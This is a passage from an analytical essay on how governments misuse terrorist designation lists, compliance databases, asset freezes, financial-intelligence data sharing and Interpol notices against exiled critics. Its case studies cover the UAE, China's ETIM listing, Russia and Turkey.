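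UN members have been negotiating a general convention on terrorism for about 25 years, and have long disagreed over, among other things, how to treat armed struggles for independence. In March 2025 Ben Saul, one of Scheinin's successors, told the Human Rights Council that vague, overbroad definitions were among the most common violations he dealt with, according to the Geneva Centre for Human Rights Advancement and Global Dialogue's *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur* (2025). States arguably need some freedom in defining terrorism, because they face different armed groups and a fixed text could miss new ones, but they don't need a definition loose enough to include peaceful opposition.

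### Regional lists and warrants

Regional bodies can spread one state's accusation without the bargaining that takes place in the Security Council. The Arab Interior Ministers' Council, for example, circulates its members' arrest requests. Freedom House's *TNR Watch February 20, 2025* (2025) reports that in December 2024 the Egyptian-Turkish poet Abdulrahman al-Qaradawi filmed a video in Damascus criticising the governments of Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Lebanon arrested him on his way back. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the arrest followed an Egyptian request and that the Council circulated another from the UAE.

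Lebanon sent Abdulrahman Yusuf Al-Qaradawi to the UAE on 8 January 2025, although he was not an Emirati. Stockwood (2026), in *Poet Abdulrahman Yusuf Al-Qaradawi released by presidential pardon*, reports that an Abu Dhabi court sentenced him to ten years in August 2026 over online statements, and that the president pardoned him about a week later. By then he had spent some 20 months in custody. The case involved a warrant rather than a designation, and Lebanon chose to honour the warrant. Still, a request sent through Interpol would have had to meet Interpol's rule against political cases.

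The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China, Russia and most of Central Asia, groups terrorism with separatism and extremism, so a peaceful campaigner for independence can fall into the same category as a terrorist. Saul said that the counter-terrorism work of regional organisations had received too little scrutiny, and he called for independent review of any sanctions lists they keep.

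### The Emirati listings of 2021 and 2025

The UAE's 2014 counter-terrorism law defines terrorism broadly. A "terrorist outcome" includes "antagonizing the state", and Human Rights Watch (2025) points out that the law does not require intent to kill or seriously injure. UN experts complained that the law's definitions are circular.

MENA Rights Group's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) describes the UAE's procedure for terrorist listings. Under a 2020 cabinet decision, the Supreme Council for National Security proposes names and the cabinet approves them. The Supreme Council needs only "reasonable grounds or sound basis for suspicion", gives no warning and does not have to wait for a criminal case. It can also propose a name at another country's request. The same decision implements the UN Security Council's lists, so the same legal framework covers members of al-Qaida and people whom only the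 UAE accuses.

A listed person can file a grievance, which goes first to the Supreme Council, which proposed the name, and then to the cabinet, which approved it. If the grievance is refused or gets no answer within 60 days, the person can go to court, but cannot appeal the court's ruling. Banks must make sure their staff do not tell a customer that a freeze is coming.

The cabinet's first list under the law, in November 2014, named 83 organisations, including Muslim charities that operate legally in the United States and Norway. In September 2021 the cabinet listed 38 people and 15 entities. Human Rights Watch found 14 of the people and two of the entities on other international lists, so apparently only the UAE had listed the other 24 people. Four of them were exiled dissidents, including Ahmed al-Nuaimi and Mohammed al-Zaabi, who both now live in Britain. The four told Human Rights Watch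 (2021) that the authorities had threatened their families with prosecution for "communicating with terrorists".

Someone who is missing from other lists is not necessarily innocent. The UAE may know of a local financier whom nobody else has noticed, and Resolution 1373 exists partly so that states can act on such knowledge. The 14 shared names also show that the list includes more than critics. But listing the four dissidents alongside them helps the government, because a foreign bank that recognises some of the names has more reason to trust the rest.

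The cabinet made its next listing on 8 January 2025, the day Lebanon handed over al-Qaradawi. It added 11 people and eight companies for alleged links to the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the UAE had designated in 2014. Human Rights Watch searched the UN, EU and British lists and found none of the 19 names. Only two of the 11 people had ever faced a terrorism accusation. Both cases were connected to a mass trial in 2013, held after a petition for political reform, in which the UAE prosecuted 94 people on charges of plotting to overthrow the government. MENA Rights Group describes three others as relatives or acquaintances of people tried in that case or a later one, and the remaining six as exiles who had never faced a charge.

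All eight companies were registered only in Britain. One ran training courses for teachers and parents and had organised a weekend of rock climbing for schoolchildren. Another taught children Arabic and ran a second-hand bookshop. A third helped students apply to British universities. Al-Zaabi once owned that company but sold his shares in September 2021, more than three years before the cabinet listed it.

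The government said it was dismantling networks that finance terrorism, according to the state news agency, cited in The New Arab's *UAE places 11 individuals, 8 UK-based entities on 'terror list'* (2025). Middle East Forum's *Emiratis Place U.K.-Based Companies on Terrorist List* is more sympathetic to the UAE than the human rights groups are, and asks whether the UAE was telling British officials that they had a Muslim Brotherhood problem. Listing companies run by Brotherhood supporters is consistent with the UAE's position that the Brotherhood is a terrorist organisation, but the government has shown no link between these companies and violence. The presence on the list of dissidents' relatives who had never spoken publicly about politics suggests that the aim was to punish families.

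People on the list learned of it from the news agency's website. The UAE can freeze whatever they own there, and anyone in the country who communicates with them risks up to life in prison. One man said his mother and sisters had stopped answering his calls. Al-Nuaimi, who owned three of the companies, lost clients, mainly from Arab countries, because they were afraid to contact him. The British authorities had not accused these businesses of anything, so the damage came from customers who did not want trouble with the UAE. By April 2025 nobody on the list had filed a grievance, at least in part because they did not trust the process. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution of 2025 Regarding Approving the List of Terrorist Persons* (2025) includes dates of birth and passport numbers, which makes it easy for a foreign bank to match the names.

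Jasem al-Shamsi, a former Emirati official, suffered the most serious known consequences, though the listing may not have caused them. Courts had already sentenced him in his absence to 15 years in prison and then to life. Turkish police detained him at an airport in March 2024, reportedly over an Interpol notice, and later released him, according to NoonPost. He moved to Syria that December, and the UAE listed him the next month. Syrian forces arrested him at a checkpoint near Damascus on 6 November 2025. A month later they had given no legal basis for holding him, Human Rights Watch (2025) reported. His wife has since renewed her appeal over his disappearance, according to The New Arab. The UAE would have had reason to want him back because of the life sentence alone, but the terrorist label also gives Syria a reason for handing him over that it can defend publicly.

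### The East Turkestan Islamic Movement

If the UAE could list these people because it needed nobody's consent, an obvious remedy is to require several states to agree. The Security Council's treatment of the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM) shows how much such a requirement can achieve. ETIM was a militant group of Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people from Xinjiang in north-western China.

In December 2001 Francis Taylor, the US State Department's senior counter-terrorism official, said in Beijing that Washington did not believe Xinjiang's Muslim separatists were part of the global terrorist network. In August 2002, also in Beijing, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage announced that the United States had designated ETIM. The Security Council's committee listed it on 11 September 2002. *Bush's pay-off to China over Iraq* (World Socialist Web Site, 2002) reports that the United States,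 China, Afghanistan and Kyrgyzstan jointly requested the listing, and argues that Washington was trading its support for China's acquiescence at the UN as it prepared for war.

American officials denied making a concession and said they had their own evidence. In May 2002 Kyrgyzstan had deported two suspected ETIM members to China, saying that they planned to attack embassies, and American officials said the group had been plotting against the US embassy in Bishkek. The United States could have been both making a concession and acting on evidence, since a government that wants China's help is likely to accept China's evidence more readily.

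The evidence about the group's earlier record is thin. In *Exploring the Nature of Uighur Nationalism*, Kan (2009), a specialist at Congress's research service, testified that no group calling itself ETIM had claimed responsibility for violence in the 1990s and that the first available mention of the name dated from 2000. Yet the committee's published reasons, the UN Security Council's *Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement*, attribute four incidents in 1998 and 1999 to the group's members, including an explosion at a railway warehouse and an armed robbery. They give a combined toll of 140 dead and 371 injured, with no breakdown. Much of the rest describes arrests and seizures by Chinese police. Militants may well have acted before anyone recorded their group's name, but outsiders cannot check this.

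The group did exist, however. Pakistani troops killed its leader, Hasan Mahsum, in October 2003. The US Treasury says his successor, Abdul Haq, had joined al-Qaida's leadership council by 2005, and a group calling itself the Turkistan Islamic Party threatened the 2008 Olympics in videos. The listing is therefore weak evidence of capture, but China's later use of the label is stronger evidence. In December 2003 China published its own list of four terrorist organisations, including ETIM, the World Uyghur Youth Congress and an information centre. The United States refused to designate the other three.

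The label also affected people whom no court had convicted. The United States held 22 Uyghurs at Guantanamo Bay, and China called them ETIM members. A Pentagon official wrote in 2008 that many had trained at an ETIM camp, but that year the government conceded that the 17 still at Guantanamo were no longer enemy combatants. It would not send them to China, where they faced persecution, and it asked more than 100 countries to take them. By early 2009 only Albania had accepted any, taking five men in 2006.

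In November 2020 the United States took ETIM off a terrorist list it uses to exclude foreigners. The American Security Project's *China, ETIM, and the Politics of Terrorist Designation Lists* quotes the State Department's reason, that for over a decade there had been "no credible evidence that ETIM continues to exist". China's foreign ministry accused Washington of double standards because the United States had co-sponsored the UN listing, according to CounterVortex's *ETIM dropped from US 'terrorist' list*. Some observers told Zhou, of the South China Morning Post, that the decision could increase the terrorist threat to China.

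The United States could reverse its own decision but not the Security Council's, which it had helped to make. The Council's entry stayed in place, and the group still appears in a copy of the UN list in Lursoft's *Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement (ETIM)*, a database record from August 2025.

### What a requirement to agree can prevent

Requiring agreement seems to keep out names that only one government fears. None of the UAE's 2025 targets was on the Security Council's list, and neither were the other three Uyghur organisations. This evidence is only suggestive, because the UAE may never have nominated anyone, and it would have had difficulty linking a target such as an Arabic book club to al-Qaida.

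The requirement works only if some member has a reason to object, and in the months after September 2001 few did. Sullivan and Hayes report that the United States proposed most of the names then added to the list, and that other members scrutinized them very little out of sympathy for the country. In 2008 the Council ordered a review of every name. By July 2010 the committee had removed 45 and kept 443. Not all of the 45 had been listed by mistake, since death is also a ground for removal, but many of the early listings were poorly founded.

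Agreement among friendly governments is an even weaker safeguard. If the Arab interior ministers had to vote on each request, the vote would do little to protect a critic of several Arab governments, because those governments would be among the voters. A state whose interests conflict with the accuser's is much more likely to ask for evidence.

Such a state can also use its veto, which is meant to stop false accusations, to protect a guilty person. The committee listed the Pakistan-based militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed in 2001. The case against its founder, Masood Azhar, was well supported, but China held up India's attempts to list him for years because Pakistan was China's ally. China gave way in May 2019, after the group had claimed a bombing that killed some 40 Indian police.

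When removing a name also requires every member's agreement, a single state can keep a doubtful name on the list. In 2010, any committee member could block a removal without giving a reason. An Ombudsperson now examines removal requests from people on the list.

A dispute about one subject can also delay decisions on others. In August, Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) reported that the dispute had so far kept the Council from agreeing who would lead its committees that year. The al-Qaida and Islamic State list did not freeze entirely, since three names came off it in October, according to Mr. Sanctions' *UNSC removes 3 from ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida sanctions* (2026).

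### What the UN's special rapporteurs found

In 2023 Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, Saul's predecessor, completed a worldwide study of how counter-terrorism measures affect civil society. Her team held 13 consultations with civil society groups. It also received 108 written submissions, including 76 from such groups and 16 from governments, and 66 responses to two surveys. The team analysed 477 letters that UN human rights experts had sent to governments between 2011 and 2022, and two decades of findings by UN treaty bodies.

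The study found that governments on every continent use the same measures and usually combine them. An activist may face prosecution, a travel ban, a frozen account and a terrorist listing, at once or one after another, and a court that lifts one leaves the others in place. When UN experts complained, governments often cited Security Council resolutions in their defence. States also shared their lists with one another and with commercial databases, so a person might have to seek removal in several places without knowing all of them.

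The method suits a study of how abuse works, but it cannot show how common abuse is. Organisations that had suffered abuse were more likely to respond, and 66 survey responses cannot represent the world's charities and campaign groups. Fear of reprisals probably also kept some of the worst-affected people from taking part. The letters are a useful check because UN experts wrote them over many years for other purposes, though complaints prompted most of them too. Ní Aoláin's team was right to reject the view that only a few bad actors were responsible, because the consistency across regions and kinds of evidence is hard to explain otherwise.

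Even the Security Council's list gave her some concern. The committee had never listed anyone solely for providing medical or humanitarian help, but it had cited medical activities among its reasons for listing two people and two entities.

### Listing by democracies

Democracies built much of this system, not always carefully. The EU created its own list under Resolution 1373 in December 2001. According to Sullivan and Hayes, officials faxed the legal texts and the first set of names to the 15 member states' foreign ministries on the day after Christmas, and they became law the next day because nobody raised a serious objection. For years a secret "clearing house" assessed new names. The EU had no procedure for notifying the people it listed, or for removing them, until it lost cases in its own courts and introduced reforms in 2007.

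Tech Against Terrorism's *Who Designates Terrorism?* (2023), a comparison of ten countries and two international bodies, found no appeal in Australia's system and no regular review in Britain's. It also found that online platforms are more willing to remove material when a government has designated the group behind it, so a poor decision can affect speech as well as money. Its main criticism of coverage, however, is that governments list too few far-right groups, which suggests that a system can protect rights poorly and still miss dangerous people.

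In New Zealand, a listed group can ask the prime minister to revoke the designation. The Emirati grievance process is formally similar, since the grievance goes back to the cabinet that made the listing. The countries differ in what other recourse a listed person has. Saul told the Human Rights Council that much of the EU's sanctions system now complies with human rights law, and credited this partly to Europe's courts. Emirati law also lets a listed person go to court, but one person listed in 2025 told Human Rights Watch that "there is no independent place that you can address or complain to".

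## The financial-risk entry: how national lists reach foreign banks

An exile in Berlin can lose a bank account because of a Turkish asset freeze or a Russian list of extremists. No law obliges a bank there to enforce either, but banks screen customers against compliance databases that copy such lists. A government that wants to cut off its critics' money abroad may therefore only have to publish their names at home.

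### From a published name to a closed account

In October 2026 Russia added the journalist Alexander Nevzorov to its list of terrorists and extremists. His entry, quoted in Российская газета's *Иноагента Александра Невзорова внесли в перечень террористов и экстремистов* (2026), gives his name, date of birth and birthplace, Leningrad, but not what he is accused of. In August a court had ordered his arrest in his absence for financing extremism and for evading his duties as a "foreign agent", a status Russia imposes on people it considers under foreign influence. The court found that he had posted a link to payment details for accounts he and his wife controlled. A foreign bank clerk who sees only the entry cannot distinguish him from someone who paid for a bombing.

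Prokopenko (2025), in *The Kremlin Has Weaponized Western Financial Checks to Punish Russian Dissidents*, describes how such an entry reaches foreign banks. When Russia updates its list, the change passes automatically to the companies that run compliance databases. The three largest databases are Dow Jones Risk & Compliance, LexisNexis and World-Check, now owned by the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG). Software scans government websites, court rulings and news stories, and Prokopenko says 95 to 99 percent of the process is automated. If a customer's status changes, the bank receives an alert that links the customer to terrorism. The bank normally stops the customer's transactions and asks for more documents. Some people clear their names, but Prokopenko writes, without giving figures, that the bank more often ends the relationship.

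Couvée describes the case of Ismail Sezgin in *Global AML Standards, Third-Party Databases Inadvertently Aiding Authoritarianism*. Sezgin is a director of a London non-profit run by followers of Fethullah Gülen, the cleric whom the Turkish government accused of plotting the failed coup of July 2016. Turkey listed Sezgin as a terrorist financier in December 2021. Within days World-Check had an entry for him, with his birth date and Turkish social security number, in a category called "non-conviction terror". In May 2022 Western Union blocked several of his transfers, asked for more personal details and then told him he could no longer use its services. Other institutions turned him down for a car lease and a mortgage.

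The sequence is not conclusive, because the payments firm Wise had closed Sezgin's personal account in October 2021, two months before Turkey listed him, without giving a reason. Barclays kept his business account, and NatWest later gave him a personal one. An alert evidently makes a refusal more likely but does not guarantee it. Companies rarely explain their refusals, so it is hard to prove that any particular one resulted from the listing.

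A government may be able to get someone into these databases without putting them on a national list, because the databases also collect "adverse media", meaning news reports that connect a person with crime. World-Check labelled Hazim Nada, an American Egyptian oil trader, a terrorist based on articles that the Emirati government had allegedly planted. It deleted the entry after nine days and apologised, but by then Nada had lost several bank accounts and, with them, his business.

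### What each company has to lose

Banks worry mainly about failing to catch a customer they should have caught. In 2012 HSBC paid $1.9 billion to settle American allegations that it had let drug cartels launder money. Prokopenko points out that no comparable penalty exists for false alerts or excessive caution. An ordinary customer brings in little profit, and having a compliance officer spend a day reading Turkish court documents could easily cost more than that.

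False alerts create work for bank employees, who have to clear them. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, has said that World-Check creates "a vast amount of redundant work" for banks and the authorities. But this may not give banks much reason to help the customer, because closing the account also stops the alerts.

The database companies have a different reason to include too much. Reimer (2026), in *The FATF's Long Shadow Over Civic Space*, argues that they compete to offer the largest possible database with the most risks, even if many are unverified. Accuracy must have some commercial value too, since buyers dislike wasted work. But a bank has more to lose from a missing name, which could lead to a huge fine, than from an unnecessary one, which wastes some staff time.

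Outsiders rarely see the contents of these products, but a security researcher found an unprotected copy of World-Check from 2014, with about 2.2 million entries. The Intercept's *Flimsy Evidence and Fringe Sources Land People on Secretive Banking Watchlist* reports what journalists from six countries found in it. The entry for the Tibetan Youth Congress, a large exile organisation, cited only a 2008 article in the state newspaper China Daily in which the Chinese government called the group terrorist. The Intercept also found that dozens of the roughly 1,300 American citizens in the "terrorism" category had never been convicted of a terrorist offence.

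Other evidence from the leak is less alarming. About three quarters of World-Check's entries covered politicians, officials and their relatives or associates. Banks are supposed to watch these people for corruption, and the entries did not necessarily accuse them of anything. The Intercept contacted listed people in the United States, and none had noticed any trouble with a bank. But most listed people never learn that they have an entry, and settled American citizens are easier customers for a bank than newly arrived refugees.

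Banks seldom give customers an explanation, because of rules against "tipping off". A bank that reports a suspicious transaction to the authorities must not tell the customer, who might move the money or destroy evidence. The rule is sensible, but Reimer describes how banks have extended it into a habit of saying as little as they can. A Turkish decree is public, so telling a customer about it would hardly reveal a secret investigation. Britain now requires written reasons for many account closures, with exceptions for suspected serious crime. Elsewhere, a customer may have to guess which database, if any, contains the entry.

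### The database companies' defence

LSEG told Couvée that it draws on official lists, enforcement actions and other reputable public sources, and that "we do not give any opinion or recommendation" about anyone in its reports. Thomson Reuters, which owned World-Check in 2017, similarly told The Intercept that an entry did not imply guilt and that customers should verify the information before acting on it.

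Part of this defence is sound. Turkey did list Sezgin, and a bank that does business in Turkey needs to know that. According to Global Sanctions, anyone who breaches a Turkish terrorism freeze can face six months to two years in prison. LSEG cited such obligations when it refused to delete Sezgin's entry. Britain's data protection regulator likewise declined to second-guess Belarus when the exiled media founder Dmitry Navosha complained about his entry in the Dow Jones database. A company that deleted every listing it considered unjust would be reviewing governments' decisions as if it were a court.

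World-Check's claim to give no opinion is harder to accept. World-Check, not Turkey, chose the label "non-conviction terror" for Sezgin, and after he complained it moved him to a more general category and added a warning about Turkey's listings. It could presumably have put the same warning on similar Turkish entries without waiting for complaints. Its advice to verify entries also has limited practical value, because banks buy these products largely to avoid doing the research themselves. An employee of an American charitable foundation that used World-Check to screen applicants told The Intercept that "if it was a hit, I usually would say no". She learned to read the sources behind each entry only after finding her own foundation in the database.

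### Russia's list

Rosfinmonitoring, Russia's financial intelligence unit (FIU), compiles the Russian list. An FIU is the national agency that receives reports of suspicious transactions from banks. Prokopenko writes that before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the list consisted mainly of Islamist militants, with Alexei Navalny and his associates added later. In late 2024 parliament widened the grounds for listing to cover political offences such as spreading "false information" about the army. Those added over a few weeks in autumn 2025 included the politician Ilya Yashin, the political scientist Ekaterina Schulmann and the food historian Pavel Syutkin.

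Rosfinmonitoring added 1,381 people to its list in 2020 and 1,774 in 2021. By mid-October 2025 it had added 3,031 that year, including 249 teenagers under 18, 81 of them under 16. Newslab.ru's *В России более 4 тыс. человек попали в список причастных к экстремизму* gives 4,011 people and 197 organisations for the whole of 2025.

Prokopenko cites the human rights project OVD-Info for a total of over 20,000 names at the end of 2024. More than a year later, Meduza's *In Russia, even death isn’t enough* (2026) also gave a total of more than 20,000, which is hard to reconcile with the 4,011 additions in between unless Russia removed many people or the counts used different methods. The latest figure, from Версия-Саратов's *Число людей, признанных в России террористами и экстремистами, превысило 23,5 тысячи*, is over 23,500 people on 10 November 2026, when the agency added 38 people and removed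 six.

Most of these people are probably not exiled critics. Prokopenko estimates that several thousand now face consequences across borders, and the rest include real militants as well as people inside Russia who have no foreign account. ПРАЙМ's *Замороженные активы экстремистов в 2025 году превысили полмиллиарда рублей* (2026) reports that the frozen assets of listed people exceeded half a billion roubles in 2025, about 6.5 million dollars at mid-2026 exchange rates. Even if that money belonged only to the people added that year, it would come to roughly 1,600 dollars each. Such small sums suggest that the list includes few major financiers, but they do not prove that the accusations are false, because terrorism can cost little.

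Leaving the list is difficult. The legal ground for the entry has to disappear, for instance because prosecutors drop the charges or a court overturns its decision, according to Meduza's *Russia’s ‘terrorists and extremists’ list is now sweeping up journalists and academics*. After Navalny died in prison in February 2024, his mother asked Rosfinmonitoring to remove him. It replied that nobody had formally told it that the criminal case was over, Meduza's *Russia refuses to remove late opposition politician Alexey Navalny from official list* (2025) reports. Meduza has found about 100 dead people on the list, so a foreign bank that treats an entry as current information about risk may be relying on an outdated record.

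Russia keeps a second list, which it does not publish. In November 2026 the human rights group Department One obtained this registry of more than 3,000 people whom the authorities suspect of terrorism, extremism or sabotage, or of financing them. Meduza's *Human rights lawyers obtain a secret Russian registry* (2026) reports that a government commission chooses the names and that Rosfinmonitoring sends them to financial institutions, which freeze those people's accounts. The people listed include the rock musician Boris Grebenshchikov and the film critic Anton Dolin. Foreign database companies could not simply copy the registry from a government website. Department One has now put it online, searchable by name, so that people can check whether they are on it. Database companies could copy the names from there, although Department One published them as evidence of abuse.

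Rosfinmonitoring has proposed letting Russian banks halt transactions when a customer's details only partly match those of a listed person, according to Meduza's *Russia’s financial watchdog proposes freezing bank accounts over partial matches* (2026). People mistaken for someone on the list could then also have their transactions halted, at least inside Russia.

Russians abroad also lose accounts for reasons unrelated to the list. In early November 2025 the payments company Revolut froze the accounts of Russian customers living in Europe on long-term visas. It cited new EU sanctions, which bar payment services to Russians and Belarusians unless they hold a residence permit or citizenship in the EU or certain neighbouring countries. Many banks have stopped serving people of Russian origin since 2022. When a bank closes a listed dissident's account, the cause may therefore be the Kremlin's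 list, measures against Russia, or both, and the bank is unlikely to say which.

### The survey of people whom Turkey listed

Turkey's asset freezes are the best place to look for measured effects, because two lawyers asked the people targeted what happened to them afterwards. The Turkish government gained new powers to freeze assets at the end of 2020 and used them in April and December 2021, in decrees against 1,147 people and organisations. Turkish Minute's *Turkey exploits global fight against terrorism financing to target critics* reports that 670 of these were accused of links to the Gülen movement. The others had alleged ties to groups such as Islamic State and the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. As in the Emirati lists, an exiled academic could appear alongside members of violent organisations.

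In 2022, Polak and Yildiz surveyed 34 people living abroad whom the two decrees had named, as they report in *Written evidence submitted by Mr Michael Polak and Mr Ali Yildiz*. Thirteen were academics and six were journalists. Twenty had refugee status, ten others had emigrated for fear of persecution, and four were dual nationals. Half lived in the EU, nine in Britain and eight in the United States or Canada.

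Nineteen of the 34 said they had run into at least one problem immediately after the decree naming them became public:

| What happened | People |
|---|---|
| A bank refused to open an account | 9 |
| A bank asked for an explanation before deciding whether to keep them | 5 |
| A bank closed an account | 3 |
| An online payment platform closed an account | 3 |
| A credit card company or bank cancelled a card | 2 |

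The entries add up to 22 because some people had more than one problem. Respondents said their banks had found the listing through World-Check or LexisNexis, and some said Turkish embassy staff had visited banks to tell them about it. The German newspaper Die Welt separately reported that Deutsche Bank had closed accounts of customers of Turkish origin for the same reason.

The survey shows that a domestic freeze can disrupt a person's finances abroad, but not how often this happens. Its 34 respondents are a small fraction of those named, and people who had lost an account had more reason to take part. The survey also had no comparison group of Turkish refugees whom the government had not listed. This matters most for refused accounts, the largest category, because refugees often struggle to open accounts anyway. Fifteen of the 34 reported no problem, so even in a group likely to overstate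 the effect, the decrees did not reliably disrupt people's finances abroad.

Of the 34 respondents, 17 had no assets in Turkey, and courts had already frozen the Turkish assets of another 12. So the decree did almost nothing to these 29 people inside the country, and Polak and Yildiz infer that its real purpose was to hurt them abroad.

That inference is reasonable, but Turkey may have had another motive. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets global standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, criticised Turkey in December 2019, partly for its poor record on freezing terrorist assets. In October 2021 FATF put Turkey on its "grey list" of countries that need closer monitoring. The pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah has described Turkey's crackdown on terrorist financiers as part of its effort to get off that list. A government under this pressure has an incentive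 to order asset freezes even when there are no assets left to freeze.

Turkey's later listings are better evidence of intent, because by then the effects were publicly known. The survey came out in 2022, and in 2023 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe condemned the practice as transnational repression. Turkey issued further decrees in August 2024 and January 2025, which brought the number of people and organisations accused of Gülen links to 703. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye freezes assets of more than 40 over terror ties* reports the government's claim that those named in the January decree had funded terrorist groups. It mentions one man in the United States who allegedly arranged money transfers to members of the movement. But nine of the organisations in the decree were American and, according to Yildiz, probably had no assets in Turkey.

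More recently the government listed the publisher of the 2022 survey, the International Journalists Association, which exiled Turkish journalists founded in Germany. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey puts overseas groups on asset freeze list over alleged Gülen links* reports that the decision cited "reasonable grounds" but described no transaction and identified no assets in Turkey. The same day, the government lifted a freeze on a Syrian man because the grounds for it no longer existed, so it sometimes reviews its list. OpenSanctions' *Türkiye Asset Freezing Sanctions List (MASAK)*, one database's copy of the Turkish freezes, contains 1,916 people and 357 legal entities.

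### RUSI's 126 cases

While the Turkish survey covers one country's targets, RUSI's *Suppression Laundering* examines the deliberate use of financial-crime rules to suppress critics in 34 countries across the Americas, Eurasia and Africa. It documents 126 targets from incidents between 2013 and 2023, and also draws on 25 interviews and four round-table discussions. Most of the incidents took place in autocracies or in countries that mix autocracy with elections, but a handful took place in democracies.

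The researchers often inferred a political purpose from circumstances such as a freeze shortly after a news organisation published a critical story, or charges against a reformer during an election campaign. Such timing is good evidence when it recurs, though a slow investigation can also coincide with these events by chance. Like Ní Aoláin's worldwide study, the collection shows how governments abuse these rules but not how common the abuse is, and it does not count everyone who has lost a foreign account because of a database entry.

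Most of the abuse was domestic. A government would freeze a group's account so that the group could not pay its staff, or charge an activist with money laundering and keep him in detention with little interest in a conviction. Only a small minority of cases involved a state using legal cooperation to reach someone abroad. This may partly reflect how hard such cases are to detect, but it suggests that cross-border repression is not the main use of these rules.

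### Bank data sent to the accuser

Governments can also obtain a dissident's bank records from abroad and use them to build a prosecution at home. FATF's standards allow an FIU to demand more information from banks, and FIUs routinely exchange what they hold through a secure network run by the Egmont Group, their international association. The group encourages members to share information "freely, spontaneously and upon request", for use only in the matter for which it was requested. An account holder may never know about the request. UN guidance that Reimer cites warns that FIUs may obtain financial data without going through a judge, and that many countries exempt them from privacy law.

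Ales Bialiatski, a Belarusian human rights campaigner who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, kept his organisation's work going through personal accounts in Poland and Lithuania because Belarus had withdrawn its legal recognition. Both countries gave the Belarusian authorities information about those accounts on request. Belarus used it to prosecute him on tax charges in 2011, which is how he learned of the exchange. Poland and Lithuania later apologised.

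Reimer presents this as an exchange with the Belarusian FIU. He also writes that Poland and Lithuania responded by suspending their legal assistance treaties with Belarus, which suggests that at least some of the data may have been sent under those treaties, through justice officials. *Suppression Laundering*, which Reimer also wrote, stated in 2024 that the project had found no abuse of the Egmont network. The case shows that democracies can hand a dissident's bank records to the government pursuing him, but it is weaker evidence that they did so through the FIU network.

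As far as is known, the bank data were accurate. The accounts existed and money had passed through them, so checking the facts in the request would not have protected Bialiatski. To protect him, Polish and Lithuanian officials would have had to ask why Belarus wanted the records of a man whose organisation it had banned. An EU specialist in legal cooperation told Reimer that governments with strong courts usually assume that requests are made in good faith, and checking each one would take considerable time. Interpol presumes that its members' data are accurate for the same practical reason, which leaves it open to the same abuse.

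Georgia may be the next case. In March 2026 its parliament required government approval for a wide range of foreign grants, including some to Georgians working on the country's politics from abroad. It also made money laundering a more serious offence if the purpose is political activity related to Georgia. Reimer worries that the government could open a laundering case against an exiled group over an unapproved grant, then request its bank records from the host country. Georgian activists told him they expected this, but he does not report any such case so far. Governments could also make similar use of Interpol's new Silver Notices, which ask police to trace suspected criminal assets.

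### Why FATF's grades missed the problem

FATF might seem well placed to stop all this. Its recommendations are not binding, but The Economist's *How strongmen abuse tools for fighting financial crime* notes that almost no country can safely ignore them. Foreign banks retreat from countries on the grey list, and countries on the black list, currently Iran, Myanmar and North Korea, are largely cut off from the dollar system.

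FATF's reviewers examine each country every ten years or so. According to RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, they assess whether the country's laws comply with FATF's recommendations and whether its measures are effective. Under the recommendations, countries should make terrorist financing a crime, be able to freeze suspect assets quickly and set up an independent FIU. Prokopenko writes that FATF checks whether a country freezes accounts correctly and carries out inspections on time, but not whether the accusation behind a freeze is justified. A country can therefore get credit for promptly freezing a blogger's account, even if the accusation against the blogger is unjustified.

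The safeguards in the recommendations can also be weaker in practice than on paper. A freeze requires only suspicion, and courts are supposed to be able to review it, but RUSI found that they sometimes leave appeals unanswered or never set a hearing date. Some banks keep an account frozen after the order has expired because they want explicit permission from the authorities before releasing the money. Reviewers who read only the statute would see the right of appeal but not these failures. Civil society groups can report them, but when RUSI published its findings in 2024, FATF offered only a general email address for doing so, and only during a country's periodic evaluation.

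Turkey's new freezing powers came out of this process. FATF's 2019 assessment found the country only partly compliant with the recommendation on non-profit organisations, and asked for focused and proportionate measures towards those at real risk of abuse by terrorists. Amnesty International's *Turkey* (2021) says that the government then rushed a law through parliament without consulting civil society, and that the law went far beyond FATF's request. FATF had not asked for a crackdown on exiles, but it later praised Turkey's "high-level political commitment" and said that the country had "substantially completed" the steps needed to leave the grey list. By then, two of the decrees against alleged Gülen supporters were already in force.

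FATF stays out of individual cases because its reviewers are not judges, and few governments would let them retry a terrorism prosecution. But reviewers could notice that a country lists children and food historians, or repeatedly orders asset freezes against people who have no assets, without deciding whether any one person is guilty. FATF has acknowledged that misuse of its standards has damaged due process, and it has twice revised its recommendation on non-profits to discourage heavy-handed regulation. Those revisions offer little to people whom a government targets as individuals, and 63 of RUSI's 126 cases involved activists, journalists, politicians and business people rather than non-profit organisations.

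## Screening before a flag circulates

In July 2021, Moroccan authorities detained Idris Hasan, a Uyghur from China, at Casablanca airport on a Chinese red notice. Interpol cancelled the notice the next month, apparently because it had received new information, but Hasan spent 43 months in a Moroccan jail, according to Tatlow's *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* (2026).

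Cancelling a flag does not undo what receivers have already done with it, so it is much better to stop an abusive flag before anybody receives it. Prior screening, in which the hub checks a flag before circulating it, can take two forms, and Interpol uses both. Screeners can examine the individual request to see whether the charge and the facts describe an ordinary crime. They can also examine the record of the state that sent it, and look harder at everything from a government that has abused the system before.

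### The task force in Lyon

Individual requests go to Interpol's vetting unit, the Notices and Diffusions Task Force. Interpol set it up in 2016 and staffed it with lawyers, police officers and operations specialists. According to Interpol's *Compliance and review*, the task force first looks, partly with software, for warning signs such as a recent change of power in the requesting country or evidence that another country has given the person asylum. If something looks doubtful, staff can ask the requesting bureau for court documents, or ask another country why it refused extradition. They then authorise or refuse the request. A refusal on political or human rights grounds ends all cooperation on the case through Interpol, though the state can still approach other countries directly.

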